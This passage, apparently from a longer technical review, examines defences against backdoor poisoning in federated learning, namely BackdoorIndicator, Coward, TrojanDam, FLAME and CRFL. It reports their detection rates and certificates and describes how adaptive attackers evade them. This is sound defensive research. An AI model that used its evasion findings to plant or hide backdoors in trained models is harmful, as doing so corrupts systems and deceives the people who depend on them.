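Many image models contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each value using a running mean μ and variance σ²:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}$$

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If σ is 2, a value of 5 becomes 1 when μ is 3 but −1 when μ is 7, so the next layer receives quite different input.

Unrelated images usually have different means and variances from the clients' data. Training on them shifts the model's running means and variances, and the clients' training shifts them back. A returned model may then fail the planted task because of these values, even if its weights still encode the task. To avoid this, the server restores the original means and variances before sending out the model, and switches to those from the planting stage when it tests the returned models. When Li and colleagues tested their own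 planted task on a single model, they could not distinguish backdoor training from honest training without the switch.

### What the server needs, and what planting costs

The server needs unrelated images, enough computing power to train the model briefly each round, and access to each client's model, so the test cannot be used with secure aggregation. Li and Dai report that the test adds little computation. They used 1,000 planted images, while DeepSight runs each model on 60,000 random inputs.

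Planting the test task seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. In the 14 long attacks on CIFAR-10 that Dai and colleagues used to test FreqFed, main-task accuracy averaged 89.7% with BackdoorIndicator and 89.8% with clipping alone. On heavily skewed data (a Dirichlet α of 0.2), it was about 86.7% with BackdoorIndicator and 88.0% with clipping alone. These figures reflect both planting and the rejection of honest clients, and the rejections may well account for most of the gap on skewed data.

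### The original experiments

Li and Dai presented BackdoorIndicator at USENIX Security 2024. They first showed a weakness in FLAME, using CIFAR-10 data with an α of 0.2. FLAME caught every malicious update when the attacker trained about as intensively as honest clients. With gentler training, the malicious updates were harder to distinguish, and FLAME caught between 0% and 39% of them while rejecting at least 40% of honest ones. The backdoor then succeeded 83% to 91% of the time.

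Li and Dai tested their method on EMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three image networks. They varied the attack, the number of malicious clients and the skew of the data, and found that BackdoorIndicator consistently did better than five earlier detection methods. Tests from 2025 contradict their argument that it should work in every federated setting because a backdoor always involves out-of-distribution inputs.

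### Honest clients that fail the test

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 clients. Ten took part in each round, and one of the ten was an attacker. The attack started at round 1,000, as in the original experiments, and lasted 200 rounds. BackdoorIndicator caught 76% to 99% of malicious updates from a simple attack, but it also rejected 23% to 58% of honest updates, or about two to five of the nine in each round.

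The cause is the bias that client E illustrates. Neural networks often label unfamiliar images confidently without good reason. Some honest models approached or exceeded the 95% threshold even when the server had not planted a test task, and planting one made the problem worse. Clients with more biased models also failed the test more often.

In the same experiment, the malicious model gave the attacker's label to most of the unrelated images even without any planting. BackdoorIndicator may therefore work largely because a backdoor makes the model tend to assign one label to strange inputs, in which case the planted task adds little. The published example covers only five clients in one round, so this is far from settled. A useful ablation would compare the full defence's precision and recall with and without planting.

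False alarms also depend on the images used in the test task. On CIFAR-10, BackdoorIndicator rejected 24% of honest updates when the server used handwritten characters from EMNIST, 14% with photos from CIFAR-100, and 57% with random noise. The main CIFAR-10 tests used EMNIST, so they probably understate how well the method can do. Li and colleagues conclude that images closer to the main task work better, but when the main task was CIFAR-100, EMNIST characters caused fewer false alarms (34%) than CIFAR-10 photos (45%). An operator with a new task would have to experiment to find which images work best.

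Unlike filters that look for outliers, BackdoorIndicator doesn't need an honest majority, because it compares each client with a fixed threshold instead of with other clients. When 70% of clients were malicious and split a trigger between them, it caught 99% of their updates and kept attack success at 12%. When the attackers had different targets, it caught only 81% of their updates, and attack success reached 67%. Li and colleagues suggest that planting the test task can contribute to such failures, because once a backdoor gets into the global model, the server's own training on images with the same label may help to maintain it.

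### Malicious clients that pass

The link between a backdoor and the planted task can also break if a malicious client's training changes the model so much that it erases the planted task. Dai and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10 with an α of 0.5, where attack success against BackdoorIndicator was 43% for the gentlest attacker and 80% for the most forceful one. FLAME and FreqFed tend to have the opposite weakness, so combining them with BackdoorIndicator might help, although neither stopped the backdoor in this case.

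BackdoorIndicator is also less reliable early in training. Dai and colleagues began their attacks when the model was only about 78% accurate. The defense missed many of the early malicious updates, and attack success in one test reached 40% before detection became reliable. Dai and colleagues don't establish why detection is weak at this stage. Perhaps all clients' updates are larger early on, so the planted task disappears from malicious models as well.

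The results after these long attacks varied enormously with the type of backdoor:

- Attack success was below 2% for triggers that affected only images from one class.
- It was 11% to 19% for backdoors based on rare, unusual images.
- It was 41% to 52% for semantic backdoors and for triggers blended faintly into the whole image.
- An attack that optimises its trigger during training reached about 80% within ten rounds and ended at 97%.

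BackdoorIndicator averaged 33% over all 14 attacks, compared with 71% for FreqFed. It was much better than most of the alternatives, but an operator couldn't rely on it without knowing what kind of backdoor to expect.

BackdoorIndicator doesn't always stop later attacks either. In Li and colleagues' tests that began at round 1,000, a stealthy version of Neurotoxin had a 79% success rate on CIFAR-10, where BackdoorIndicator caught only about half of the malicious updates, but it caught 96% on CIFAR-100.

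### Coward: treating a lost task as the warning sign

Coward relies on the finding that backdoors with different target labels interfere with each other. The server plants its own backdoor, which Li and colleagues call a watermark, and rejects clients whose training destroys it.

The planted task has two parts. First, the server gives each class of unrelated images a fixed label, so it might label every handwritten 0 as a plane. BackdoorIndicator assigns labels at random, so similar images can get different ones, and Li and colleagues blame this for some of its instability. Second, the server adds a trigger to a fifth of the images and trains the model to give them all the same label. When clients return their models, the server rejects any that give this label to fewer than 5% of the triggered images.

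A bias towards one label now does less harm, because the trigger usually outweighs it and a model that favours the watermark's label passes easily. In one set of tests, honest clients mostly scored above 50%, while the attacker's score fell almost to zero.

The table compares how the two defences perform against a simple attack. Each cell gives the share of malicious updates caught, the share of honest updates rejected and the attack success rate, in per cent.

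| Dataset and skew | BackdoorIndicator | Coward |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.9 | 97.5 / 23.0 / 9.4 | 99.0 / 3.9 / 10.3 |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.3 | 93.0 / 31.0 / 24.2 | 99.0 / 9.6 / 10.0 |
| CIFAR-100, α = 0.9 | 95.0 / 47.0 / 1.3 | 98.0 / 2.9 / 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100, α = 0.3 | 76.0 / 43.6 / 46.8 | 98.0 / 8.6 / 1.0 |
| EMNIST, α = 0.9 | 99.0 / 57.8 / 10.0 | 98.0 / 1.6 / 10.0 |
| EMNIST, α = 0.3 | 96.0 / 45.6 / 10.2 | 98.0 / 8.3 / 10.0 |

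When an adaptive attacker tried to preserve the watermark, Coward caught 62.5% of malicious updates, down from 100%. The attack still succeeded only 23% of the time, compared with 91% without a defence, partly because preserving the watermark weakened the attacker's backdoor.

The results are strong, but two difficult cases remain largely untested. The attacker's target was label 0 by default, and Li and colleagues tried every watermark label except 0. If the two labels were the same, Li and Dai's original finding implies that the backdoor would help preserve the watermark, and Coward could miss the attack. The attacks also started late and lasted 200 rounds, so the results don't show whether Coward copes with the early, persistent attacks that got past BackdoorIndicator.

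### TrojanDam: planting without a test

Dai and colleagues concluded that no detector will catch every malicious update over hundreds of rounds. TrojanDam therefore uses unrelated images to make the global model harder to backdoor. The reasoning is that backdoors mostly occupy parameters that honest training rarely changes. If the server uses the images to train those parameters for another task, honest clients will return models that still use them, and averaging should cancel much of the attacker's change.

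In each round, the server adds fresh noise and new random labels to 800 unrelated images. It also takes 300 unrelated images and labels them with the global model's own predictions, as a substitute for real training data. It compares the gradients with and without the first set to find the parts of the network that the random labels affect most, and trains only those parts, about 15% of the parameters. Later, it clips the clients' updates before averaging them.

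In the 14 long attacks, TrojanDam kept the average success rate at 15%, less than half the rate under BackdoorIndicator. The optimised attack's success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Attackers who knew how TrojanDam selects parameters and tried to work around it succeeded about 20% of the time.

TrojanDam lowers main-task accuracy more than BackdoorIndicator does. In one long attack, accuracy was 86.7% with 800 randomly labelled images, compared with 90.2% without an attack. With 200 images, accuracy was 89.0%, but the attack's success rate passed 35% after 588 rounds, rather than 2,104 with 800 images. The choice of images also mattered. Replacing CIFAR-100 photos with EMNIST characters raised one attack's success rate from 23% to 65%.

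## FLAME: filtering, clipping and adding noise to the global model

FLAME is a static defence in which the server discards local models that point in unusual directions, clips the rest, averages them and adds random noise to the average. Because the filter may miss some malicious models, the clipping and noise are meant to weaken any backdoor that gets through. The server adds noise in every round and never runs the model to check whether it contained a backdoor or whether the noise removed it.

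In the original experiments, FLAME kept attack success at or below 4%. However, its filter often discarded more honest clients than malicious ones, and the theory behind the noise doesn't show that the amounts used are enough.

### Clipping and noise before FLAME

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues tested clipping and noise on digits handwritten by 3,383 people. The server drew 30 clients per round, one of them malicious. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s written by certain people as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. Clipping updates to a maximum length of 3 stopped the attack and hardly affected accuracy on the main task. A limit of 5 didn't stop it, but adding a little Gaussian noise then weakened the backdoor with little loss of accuracy on the main task.

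Sun and colleagues found these settings by trial and error and had no general method for choosing them. As with TASER and AlignIns, an operator who doesn't know the trigger can't tune the settings this way. The same techniques worked less well on other tasks. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), by Naseri and colleagues, repeated the experiment with three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments. Clipping left their success rates between 60% and 70%, and adding noise lowered them by only a few more percentage points.

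More noise would weaken a backdoor further, but the server can't identify which parameters the backdoor depends on, so it has to add noise to all of them. Honest clients then spend part of the next round repairing the damage. In word-prediction experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, clipping and noise strong enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced main-task accuracy.

A fixed amount of noise is especially hard to choose because updates get shorter as training progresses. Noise that is harmless early on can outweigh the small improvements made later. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* that heavy noise cut a face-recognition model's accuracy from 69.5% to 34.4% in a privacy test without a backdoor.

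### What differential privacy guarantees

The combination of clipping and noise comes from differential privacy, which limits how much the result of a computation can reveal about any one person's data. It does this by making the result almost as likely without that person's data as with it. Formally, a randomised procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one record and any set of results *A*,

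$$P[M(D_1) \in A] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D_2) \in A] + \delta$$

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. A "record" can be a single training example or a client's entire dataset. Clipping limits how much one record can change the result, and the noise hides the change that remains.

The same guarantee limits poisoning. Suppose training would produce a model with a certain backdoor 1% of the time if a particular client were honest. If the procedure protects whole clients with ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ, that client can raise the chance to at most $e^{0.5}$ × 1%, or about 1.6%, whatever data it uses. But the protection weakens quickly as more attackers collude. For ten clients the factor is $e^{5}$, or about 148, so the upper limit is above 100% and the guarantee no longer restricts them.

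A small ε requires a lot of noise. Sun and colleagues called their version "weak" differential privacy because they added far less than a useful privacy guarantee would need. In one of the tests by Naseri and colleagues, a real guarantee with ε = 2.5 reduced attack success to 10%, compared with 14% for weak noise, but main-task accuracy fell to 67%. (CRFL, a defence that takes a vote among noisy copies of the model, uses noise to obtain a different kind of guarantee.)

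### A round of FLAME

FLAME's designers, a team led from the Technical University of Darmstadt, presented *FLAME* at the USENIX Security conference in 2022. Their idea was to remove the most harmful updates first, so that a small amount of noise would be enough for the rest. Each round has six steps:

1. The server computes the cosine distance between every pair of local models.
2. It runs HDBSCAN with a minimum group size of just over half the clients, and discards every model outside the resulting group.
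3. It measures the length of every client's update, including those of discarded clients, and takes the median as the clipping limit.
4. It shortens any accepted update that is longer than the limit.
5. It averages the accepted models with equal weights.
6. It adds Gaussian noise to every parameter of the average, with a standard deviation proportional to the clipping limit.

If $\Delta_k$ is client *k*'s update, the clipping limit and the clipped update are

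$$S_t = \operatorname{median}_k \|\Delta_k\|, \qquad \Delta_k^{\text{clip}} = \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{S_t}{\|\Delta_k\|}\right)$$

and the noise level is

$$\sigma_t = \lambda S_t, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

In the experiments, λ was 0.001 for images and word prediction and 0.01 for network traffic.

Because of the minimum group size in step 2, HDBSCAN can find only one group. Earlier defences always made two groups and discarded the smaller, which fails if there are no attackers or if attackers plant several different backdoors. The limit in step 3 is the median, so it stays within the range of honest clients' update lengths as long as most clients are honest. The median also falls as training progresses, so the noise shrinks along with the updates.

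Suppose that seven clients return models, and the server's clustering puts all of them except G in one group.

| Client | Update length | In the group? | Length after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | Yes | 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | Yes | 0.8 |
| C | 0.9 | Yes | 0.9 |
| D | 1.0 | Yes | 1.0 |
| E | 1.25 | Yes | 1.0 |
| F | 4.0 | Yes | 1.0 |
| G | 2.0 | No | Discarded |

The median of the seven lengths is 1.0, so the server shortens E's update by a fifth and F's by three quarters. If F is an attacker who enlarged an otherwise normal-looking update, clipping reduces that update's contribution to the average from 4/6 (0.67) to 1/6 (0.17). With λ = 0.001, the server then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each parameter.

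If the model has a million parameters, this noise has a total length of about 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1, the same as a fully clipped update. But the noise is spread over a million directions, so it typically amounts to only 0.001 along the direction of F's update, compared with F's contribution of 0.17. That is too small to cancel a malicious update directly. To remove the backdoor, the noise would have to disturb a delicate combination of many parameters or build up over many rounds.

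### Why filtering and clipping should reduce the noise needed

For a given ε and δ, the noise that differential privacy requires is proportional to the sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the result. FLAME treats a clean dataset and a poisoned one as the two datasets in the definition, and calls a model "backdoor-free" if training gives nearly the same model on both. It argues that malicious models with unusual directions or lengths have high sensitivity. Filtering removes the unusual directions and clipping removes the unusual lengths, so what remains needs less noise. In the example, if the sensitivity equaled the length of the longest accepted update, clipping F from 4.0 to 1.0 would cut the required noise to a quarter.

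The proof covers only linear models, whose output for an input *x* is

$$w \cdot x = \|w\|\,\|x\|\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the parameters and the input. Changing the length or direction of *w* therefore changes the output directly. Neural networks have no such simple formula, and FLAME's designers acknowledge that they rely on experiments there.

Some of the other assumptions are also strong. The server can't measure sensitivity without the clients' data, so the argument uses the clipping limit instead, on the hypothesis that sensitivity rises with the size of the model's parameters. The calculation also doesn't account for how the filter depends on the data. One malicious client can affect which honest clients the server accepts, and so change the average by more than its own clipped update would.

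The most serious problem is the size of ε, which ranged from 395 to 4,191 in the experiments. Even at 395, the definition allows one record to make a result up to $e^{395}$ times more likely, a number with 172 digits, so the guarantee excludes practically nothing, for privacy or for backdoors. The standard proof of the formula for λ also requires ε to be below 1. The theory gives a reason to scale the noise with the clipping limit, but experiments are needed to show whether FLAME's small amounts of noise remove backdoors.

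FLAME tests the argument on network traffic from household devices, with 40 of 100 clients malicious. Each cell below gives attack success, then main-task accuracy, both in per cent.

| Noise level σ | Noise only | Filtering and noise | Filtering, clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 80.5 | 0 / 100 |
| 0.08 | 3.5 / 66.7 | 0 / 66.7 | 0 / 100 |
| 0.10 | 0 / 54.2 | 0 / 66.1 | 0 / 87.6 |

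Without filtering and clipping, the noise had to be ten times as strong to stop the attack completely, and at that strength it ruined the model. This supports the claim that filtering and clipping reduce the noise needed. But the table has no row for zero noise, and in other tests on this data the filter rejected every malicious model, so there may have been no backdoor left for the noise to remove.

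### The original experiments

The main comparison used an attack that trains malicious models to stay close to honest ones. The table again gives attack success and main-task accuracy.

| Defence | Reddit | CIFAR-10 | Device traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – / 22.7 | – / 92.2 | – / 100 |
| No defence | 100 / 22.6 | 81.9 / 89.8 | 100 / 100 |
| Clipping and noise only | 14.0 / 18.9 | 0 / 78.9 | 14.8 / 82.3 |
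| Median | 0 / 22.0 | 0 / 50.1 | 0 / 87.7 |
| FLAME | 0 / 22.3 | 0 / 91.9 | 0 / 99.8 |

FLAME stopped the backdoor on all three datasets with almost no loss of accuracy, while clipping and noise without the filter lowered accuracy by 13 points on CIFAR-10. FLAME also reduced the success rates of three other attacks on CIFAR-10 to between 0.5% and 4.0%. The paper reports that main-task accuracy fell by less than 0.4% in all experiments, but its results include larger drops, from 84.3% to 79.3% in the test with rare, unusual images and from 68.8% to 65.1% in another test.

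#### The parts tested separately

The filter's precision was low, at 22% on Reddit, 24% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on device traffic. (The paper calls this figure the "true positive rate", but its formula is for precision.) On Reddit, the filter caught every malicious model but discarded 3.5 honest models for each malicious one. On CIFAR-10, about 14% of the models it accepted were malicious, but the later steps still kept attack success at zero.

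On device traffic, setting the clipping limit by the median stopped the backdoor and kept main-task accuracy high. A fixed limit of 0.5 also stopped the backdoor but reduced accuracy to zero, and a fixed limit of 10 let the attack succeed every time once 35% of the malicious clients' data was poisoned. On CIFAR-10, a cruder combination of two-group clustering, a fixed limit and fixed noise left attack success at 52%.

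The best evidence that clipping and noise can remove backdoors comes from a test in which the filter caught none of the malicious clients. Eighty of the 200 clients were malicious, and each poisoned a different share of its data, which left no clear gap between honest and malicious models. Based on the published rates, the filter also appears to have rejected about 80 of the 120 honest clients, leaving a group that was two thirds malicious. Using all of FLAME's steps reduced attack success from 100% with the filter alone to zero, with main-task accuracy at 100%.

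The FLAME paper credits the noise for the result, but this test doesn't separate the effect of noise from that of clipping. In other tests that varied λ on images and device traffic, more noise lowered attack success but also hurt performance on the main task. It still isn't clear how often FLAME needs noise once clipping is in place.

#### Attackers who know the defence

*Hammer and Anvil* tested FLAME on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who sees every honest update before sending any malicious ones. A real attacker is unlikely to know that much, so the results are a worst case. The attack success rate was 56% with two malicious clients out of 20, and 98% with eight. On MNIST, a simpler task, the attacker needed eight malicious clients to defeat FLAME.

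According to the paper, subtle changes made by many clients can pass all three of FLAME's defenses, because clustering stops updates in unusual directions, clipping stops large updates, and noise works best against a small number of attackers. In these tests, briefly retraining the global model on 2,000 clean images kept attack success at 14% even with eight malicious clients. However, accuracy was 75%, compared with 80% for FLAME alone, and the server needed its own clean data.

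### The private version

FLAME's noise is too weak to protect clients' privacy, and the server needs access to every local model to filter them. A private version of FLAME therefore uses secure two-party computation. Each client splits its update into two parts that add up to the original and sends one to each of two servers. The servers then carry out FLAME's steps together without either having access to a complete update. The updates stay private only if the two servers don't collude.

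HDBSCAN takes a lot of computation to run this way, so the private version uses a simpler clustering algorithm, DBSCAN. Accuracy didn't drop noticeably, and on CIFAR-10 DBSCAN caught all the malicious models, whereas HDBSCAN had missed some.

The private version of FLAME was up to about a thousand times slower. With 100 clients and the Reddit model of 20 million parameters, one round took about six hours on two powerful servers with a fast connection between them. FLAME considers this acceptable because phones are often offline and rounds are slow anyway. But the Reddit model in DeepSight's tests had trained for 5,000 rounds, which would take about three and a half years at this speed. The private version looks more practical for small models.

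### Rounds without an attacker

When every client is honest, FLAME still filters, clips about half of the updates and adds noise. The filter probably does the most harm, because it tends to discard a large share of clients whether or not they are malicious. *Fedward* (2023), which proposes a different clustering method, points out that FLAME sets a minimum group size but no limit on distance. HDBSCAN selects the densest majority, so it can leave out an honest model just because the others are slightly closer together.

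The published figures suggest that the filter often rejects honest clients. In one test on device traffic, 40 of 100 clients were malicious and the filter caught all of them with a precision of 95.2%, so it must have rejected 42 clients. The 60% precision reported earlier for device traffic also corresponds to 42 rejections if 25 clients were malicious, as in another of FLAME's tests. If the filter rejects about as many clients when nobody is attacking, around 40% of honest clients lose their influence in each round.

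A later experiment in *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits this pattern. It drew 30 clients per round on MNIST. When two, four or six of them were malicious, FLAME kept 57%, 63% and 70% of the honest updates, or 16 to 17 each time. The smallest group FLAME's filter allows is 16. The honest clients added privacy noise to their own updates, which may have made the clustering less reliable than usual. When the attackers added such noise too, FLAME had more trouble distinguishing them from honest clients, and attack success rose from 11% to as much as 69%.

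The rejections didn't slow training much in the original tests. With only honest clients, FLAME needed 1.67 extra rounds on average, and at most four, to come within 1% of the accuracy reached without a defence. But in each of these tests, all the clients had traffic from the same type of device, so the remaining clients could largely make up for those the server rejected.

The loss would matter more if the server kept rejecting the same clients with unusual data, as AlignIns might. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) found in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* that FLAME rejected 18% to 26% of honest updates under three attacks, but they don't report whether it kept rejecting the same clients. With their own defence, FedMAST, five clients accounted for a third of the wrongly rejected updates, although they had sent only 6.5% of the honest ones. FLAME keeps no record of earlier rounds, so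 a server using it wouldn't notice such a pattern.

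## CRFL: voting over noisy copies of the model

CRFL is a dynamic defence that uses noise during both training and classification. After every training round, the server adds noise to the global model, much as FLAME does. To classify an input, it runs many noisy copies of the finished model and returns the label that most of them output. In *CRFL*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved that if enough copies give the same label and the poisoning is below a size the server can calculate, an unpoisoned model would have given that label too.

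Researchers call such a guarantee a certificate. It covers every attack within its stated limits, including attacks that no one has tried in an experiment. CRFL's proof applies only to simple models, faint triggers and attackers who act in a single round. Voting among models trained on separate groups of clients gives a stronger guarantee, but each model learns from less data.

### Training and voting

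Each round begins with ordinary federated averaging across all clients. The server then clips the global model's parameter vector to a maximum length ρ, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter and sends the noisy model to the clients for the next round.

After the last round, the server clips the model and makes *M* noisy copies of it (1,000 in the experiments). It keeps these copies, runs all of them on every input and takes a vote among their predictions. If the vote is too close, it gives no answer.

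The server never examines individual updates, so CRFL is compatible with secure aggregation. It also never excludes an honest client for having unusual data.

*RAB* (2020), an earlier defence for centralised training, adds noise to the training examples rather than to the model, and trains a separate model on each noisy dataset. CRFL trains only one model, and its server needs no data.

### What a vote certifies

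Suppose 900 of 1,000 copies label an image as a 3 and the other 100 label it as an 8. Another 1,000 copies might split slightly differently, so the server allows for a margin of error. If it accepts an error probability α of 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2M}} = \sqrt{\frac{6.91}{2000}} \approx 0.059$$

The server therefore assumes that the leading label's true share, $p_A$, is at least 0.841 and that the runner-up's, $p_B$, is at most 0.159.

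The certificate depends on how different the clean and poisoned models can be before the winner might change. CRFL measures the difference by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as samples from them become easier to tell apart. The largest divergence that can't change the winner is

$$d = -\ln\left(1-\left(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B}\right)^2\right)$$

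In the example, *d* is 0.313. To convert this into a size of attack, CRFL uses the bound

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{d\,\sigma_s^2}{2R\,L^2\,C\,\sum_{i=1}^{R}\left(p_i\,\gamma_i\,\tau_i\,\eta_i\,\frac{q_i}{b_i}\right)^2}}, \qquad C=\prod_{t=s+1}^{T}\left(2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho_t}{\sigma_t}\right)-1\right)$$

The certificate holds if the length of the attacker's trigger, meaning the square root of the summed squared changes to an example, is below *r*. The symbols are as follows, with their values from the standard MNIST experiment.

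| Symbol | Meaning | MNIST value |
|---|---|---|
| $R$ | Number of attackers | 1 |
| $p_i$ | Attacker *i*'s weight in the average | 0.05, if 20 clients count equally |
| $\gamma_i$ | Factor by which the attacker enlarges the update | 10 |
| $\tau_i$ | Training steps the attacker takes in the round | 30 |
| $\eta_i$ | Attacker's learning rate | 0.001 |
| $q_i/b_i$ | Poisoned share of each training batch | 5/100 |
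| $L$ | Limit on how fast the gradient changes as an example changes | 4.12 |
| $s$, $T$ | Round of the attack, and last round | 10, and when training converges |
| $\sigma_t$ | Noise level in round *t* | 0.01 |
| $\rho_t$ | Clipping limit in round *t* | 2 + 0.1*t* |
| $\Phi$ | Cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve | – |

With these values, *C* is almost exactly 1 and *r* is about 1.28. Turning one black pixel white makes a change of length 1, and turning two white makes a change of length 1.41, so the certificate covers a one-pixel white trigger but not a two-pixel one. The next table shows how the result depends on the vote.

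| Votes | $p_A$ | $p_B$ | $d$ | Certified length $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 0 | 0.941 | 0.059 | 0.754 | 1.99 |
| 900 to 100 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 0.313 | 1.28 |
| 600 to 400 | 0.541 | 0.459 | 0.003 | 0.13 |
| 550 to 450 | 0.491 | 0.509 | – | No answer |

The server doesn't have to determine whether its model is poisoned. If 3 wins the vote by 900 to 100 and any attack was within the limits, a clean model would also have output 3.

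### How the proof works

The proof compares two imaginary training runs that are identical except for the attacker's data in one round.

The proof first bounds how far apart the two global models can be after that round. Adding a trigger of length *r* to an example changes its gradient by at most *Lr*. Because the loss function is convex, ordinary training steps don't push the two local models further apart, so the gap grows only by a limited amount at each step. With one attacker, the global models differ by at most $2p\gamma\tau\eta(q/b)Lr$. In the MNIST example, this bound is about 0.0062*r*, or 0.008 at the certified length.

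The server then adds noise to both models. Two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and centres a distance *D* apart have a KL divergence of $D^2/(2\sigma^2)$. For a distance of 0.0079 and σ = 0.01, the divergence is 0.313, which is the limit set by the vote.

In later rounds, all clients train on clean data in both runs. Applying the same random process to two distributions can't make them easier to tell apart, and usually makes it harder. Clipping keeps both models within a ball of radius ρ, and fresh noise makes their distributions overlap, so each round multiplies the bound on their divergence by at most 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1. The product of these factors is *C*.

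### The assumptions

The certificate requires all of the following:

- The loss function is smooth and convex, so it has no separate valleys in which two training runs could end up. Logistic regression, a one-layer classifier, satisfies this, but neural networks with hidden layers generally don't.
- The gradient has a known limit *L*. Xie and colleagues derive one only for logistic regression.
- Clients use a small enough learning rate.
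- All the attackers strike in the same round, and only once. Before and afterwards, they train honestly on clean data.
- In that round, the attackers follow the normal training procedure on partly poisoned data and then multiply their updates by a fixed factor.

The operator also has to supply the number of attackers, the poisoned share and the enlargement factor, none of which a real server would know. Assuming the worst case would shorten the certified length, which is inversely proportional to each of these values when the attackers are identical. In the MNIST example, the attacker could poison every example instead of 5%, and enlarge the update by a factor of 20 instead of 10 to cancel the averaging completely. The certified length would then fall from 1.28 to 0.03.

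Xie and colleagues suggest covering attacks at regular intervals by repeating the analysis for each one, but their theorem and experiments deal with a single attack. The certificate does not cover the attacks that Dai and colleagues used against other defences, which had a malicious client in every round for hundreds of rounds.

### The original experiments

Xie and colleagues trained logistic regression models on MNIST, on EMNIST's 47 classes of digits and letters, and on 1.8 million loan records divided by US state. By default, one client attacked once, in round 10 for images and round 6 for loans. The trigger had a length of 0.1, the same as changing one pixel by a tenth of the range from black to white.

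The CRFL experiments measured certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and whose certificate covers an attack of a given size. More training noise allowed the server to certify larger triggers but lowered accuracy. The noise added for the vote lowered accuracy only slightly further. Certified sizes shrank with more attackers, more poisoned data or larger enlargement factors, as the formula predicts. They grew with more clients, because each attacker then had less weight. Replacing the plain average with a rule that gives outliers less weight also increased them greatly.

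Fang and Chen ran three backdoor attacks against CRFL and saw the same trade-off in practice. Stronger noise gave better certificates but clearly reduced accuracy.

Training for more rounds after the attack improved certified accuracy but didn't increase the largest certified size, although the theory predicts that later rounds should help. Xie and colleagues blame numerical problems in computing Φ, but perfect arithmetic would make no visible difference. Right after the attack on MNIST, ρ/σ is 310, and the exact factor differs from 1 by less than $10^{-20{,}000}$.

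ρ/σ would have to be about 2.7 for 100 later rounds to halve the divergence. With a clipping limit of 3, the noise level would then be 1.1, over a hundred times the level in the experiments. An MNIST logistic regression model has 7,850 parameters, so the noise would have a total length of about 98, compared with 3 for the model itself, and would make the model useless. The improvement in certified accuracy probably came from ordinary training, which made the model more accurate and its votes more decisive.

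### Do the certificates cover real attacks?

The certified sizes in the experiments look adequate for a trigger of length 0.1, but many backdoor studies use far more visible patterns. A solid white 3 by 3 square on a black background has length 3, which is more than the MNIST example can certify even with a unanimous vote. Length is also a poor measure of a semantic backdoor, such as one that relabels green cars. Xie and colleagues propose treating such an attack as replacing whole examples, which would mean much greater lengths.

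The published sizes also leave out the change of label. A backdoor attacker adds a trigger and relabels the example, and the general theorem counts both changes, but the formula for *L* used in the experiments assumes that the label stays the same. If labels are lists of zeros with a single 1, the change from one label to another has length 1.41, which is above 1.28. Bounding the two changes separately might give a better result, but the experiments don't do this.

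Another problem with *L* is that its proof requires each input to have length at most 1, and scaling every pixel to between 0 and 1 doesn't ensure this. A typical MNIST image has a length of about 9.4, calculated from the dataset's average brightness and variation. If the experiments only scaled the pixels, the same argument gives an *L* of about 29 instead of 4.12, and the certified length in the example drops from 1.28 to about 0.18.

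The proof also defines the unpoisoned model as the one that would result if the attacker trained on clean data but still enlarged the update by the same factor. The certificate therefore covers the effect of the poisoned data, but not any damage from enlarging the update.

The vote and the proof don't seem to match exactly either. The proof compares all the models that could result from the random noise added since the attack, but the 1,000 copies come from a single training run and differ only in the final noise. Estimating the shares in the proof would apparently require repeating the training many times.

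CRFL currently has no valid certificate for large neural networks, because their loss isn't convex and nobody has supplied a suitable *L*. The noise is also harder to tolerate. At σ = 0.01, its total length is 10 for a model with a million parameters, compared with 0.9 for the MNIST model. An operator could still use the vote as an uncertified defence, but every prediction would take 1,000 runs of the model. That requires little compute for logistic regression but is impractical for a phone keyboard that suggests a word after every tap.

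### Voting across groups of clients

A server can get a more general certificate by training separate models on different clients. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides the clients into groups and trains one model per group, using any federated method. The models then vote on each input. In the simpler version, the server assigns each client to one group by hashing its user ID, so a malicious client can change at most one vote, no matter what it sends or how many rounds it attacks.

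If the leading label has $n_A$ votes and the runner-up has $n_B$, the result is safe against

$$m = \left\lfloor\frac{n_A-n_B-u}{2}\right\rfloor$$

malicious clients, where *u* is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Suppose 20 models vote 15 to 3, with two votes for other labels. Each malicious client can take a vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. Five leave the leader ahead by 10 to 8, and six produce a tie.

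The proof makes no assumptions about the loss function, the trigger or the size of the update. With 1,000 clients in 500 groups, FLCert's certified accuracy on MNIST against any attack by 100 malicious clients was 81% when the data was IID and about 74% when it was moderately skewed.

Cao and colleagues put CRFL's certified accuracy at zero when even one client is malicious, because a malicious client can change its data by any amount and CRFL's certificate covers only limited changes. The zero doesn't mean that they broke CRFL with an attack. Without malicious clients, CRFL was more accurate than FLCert.

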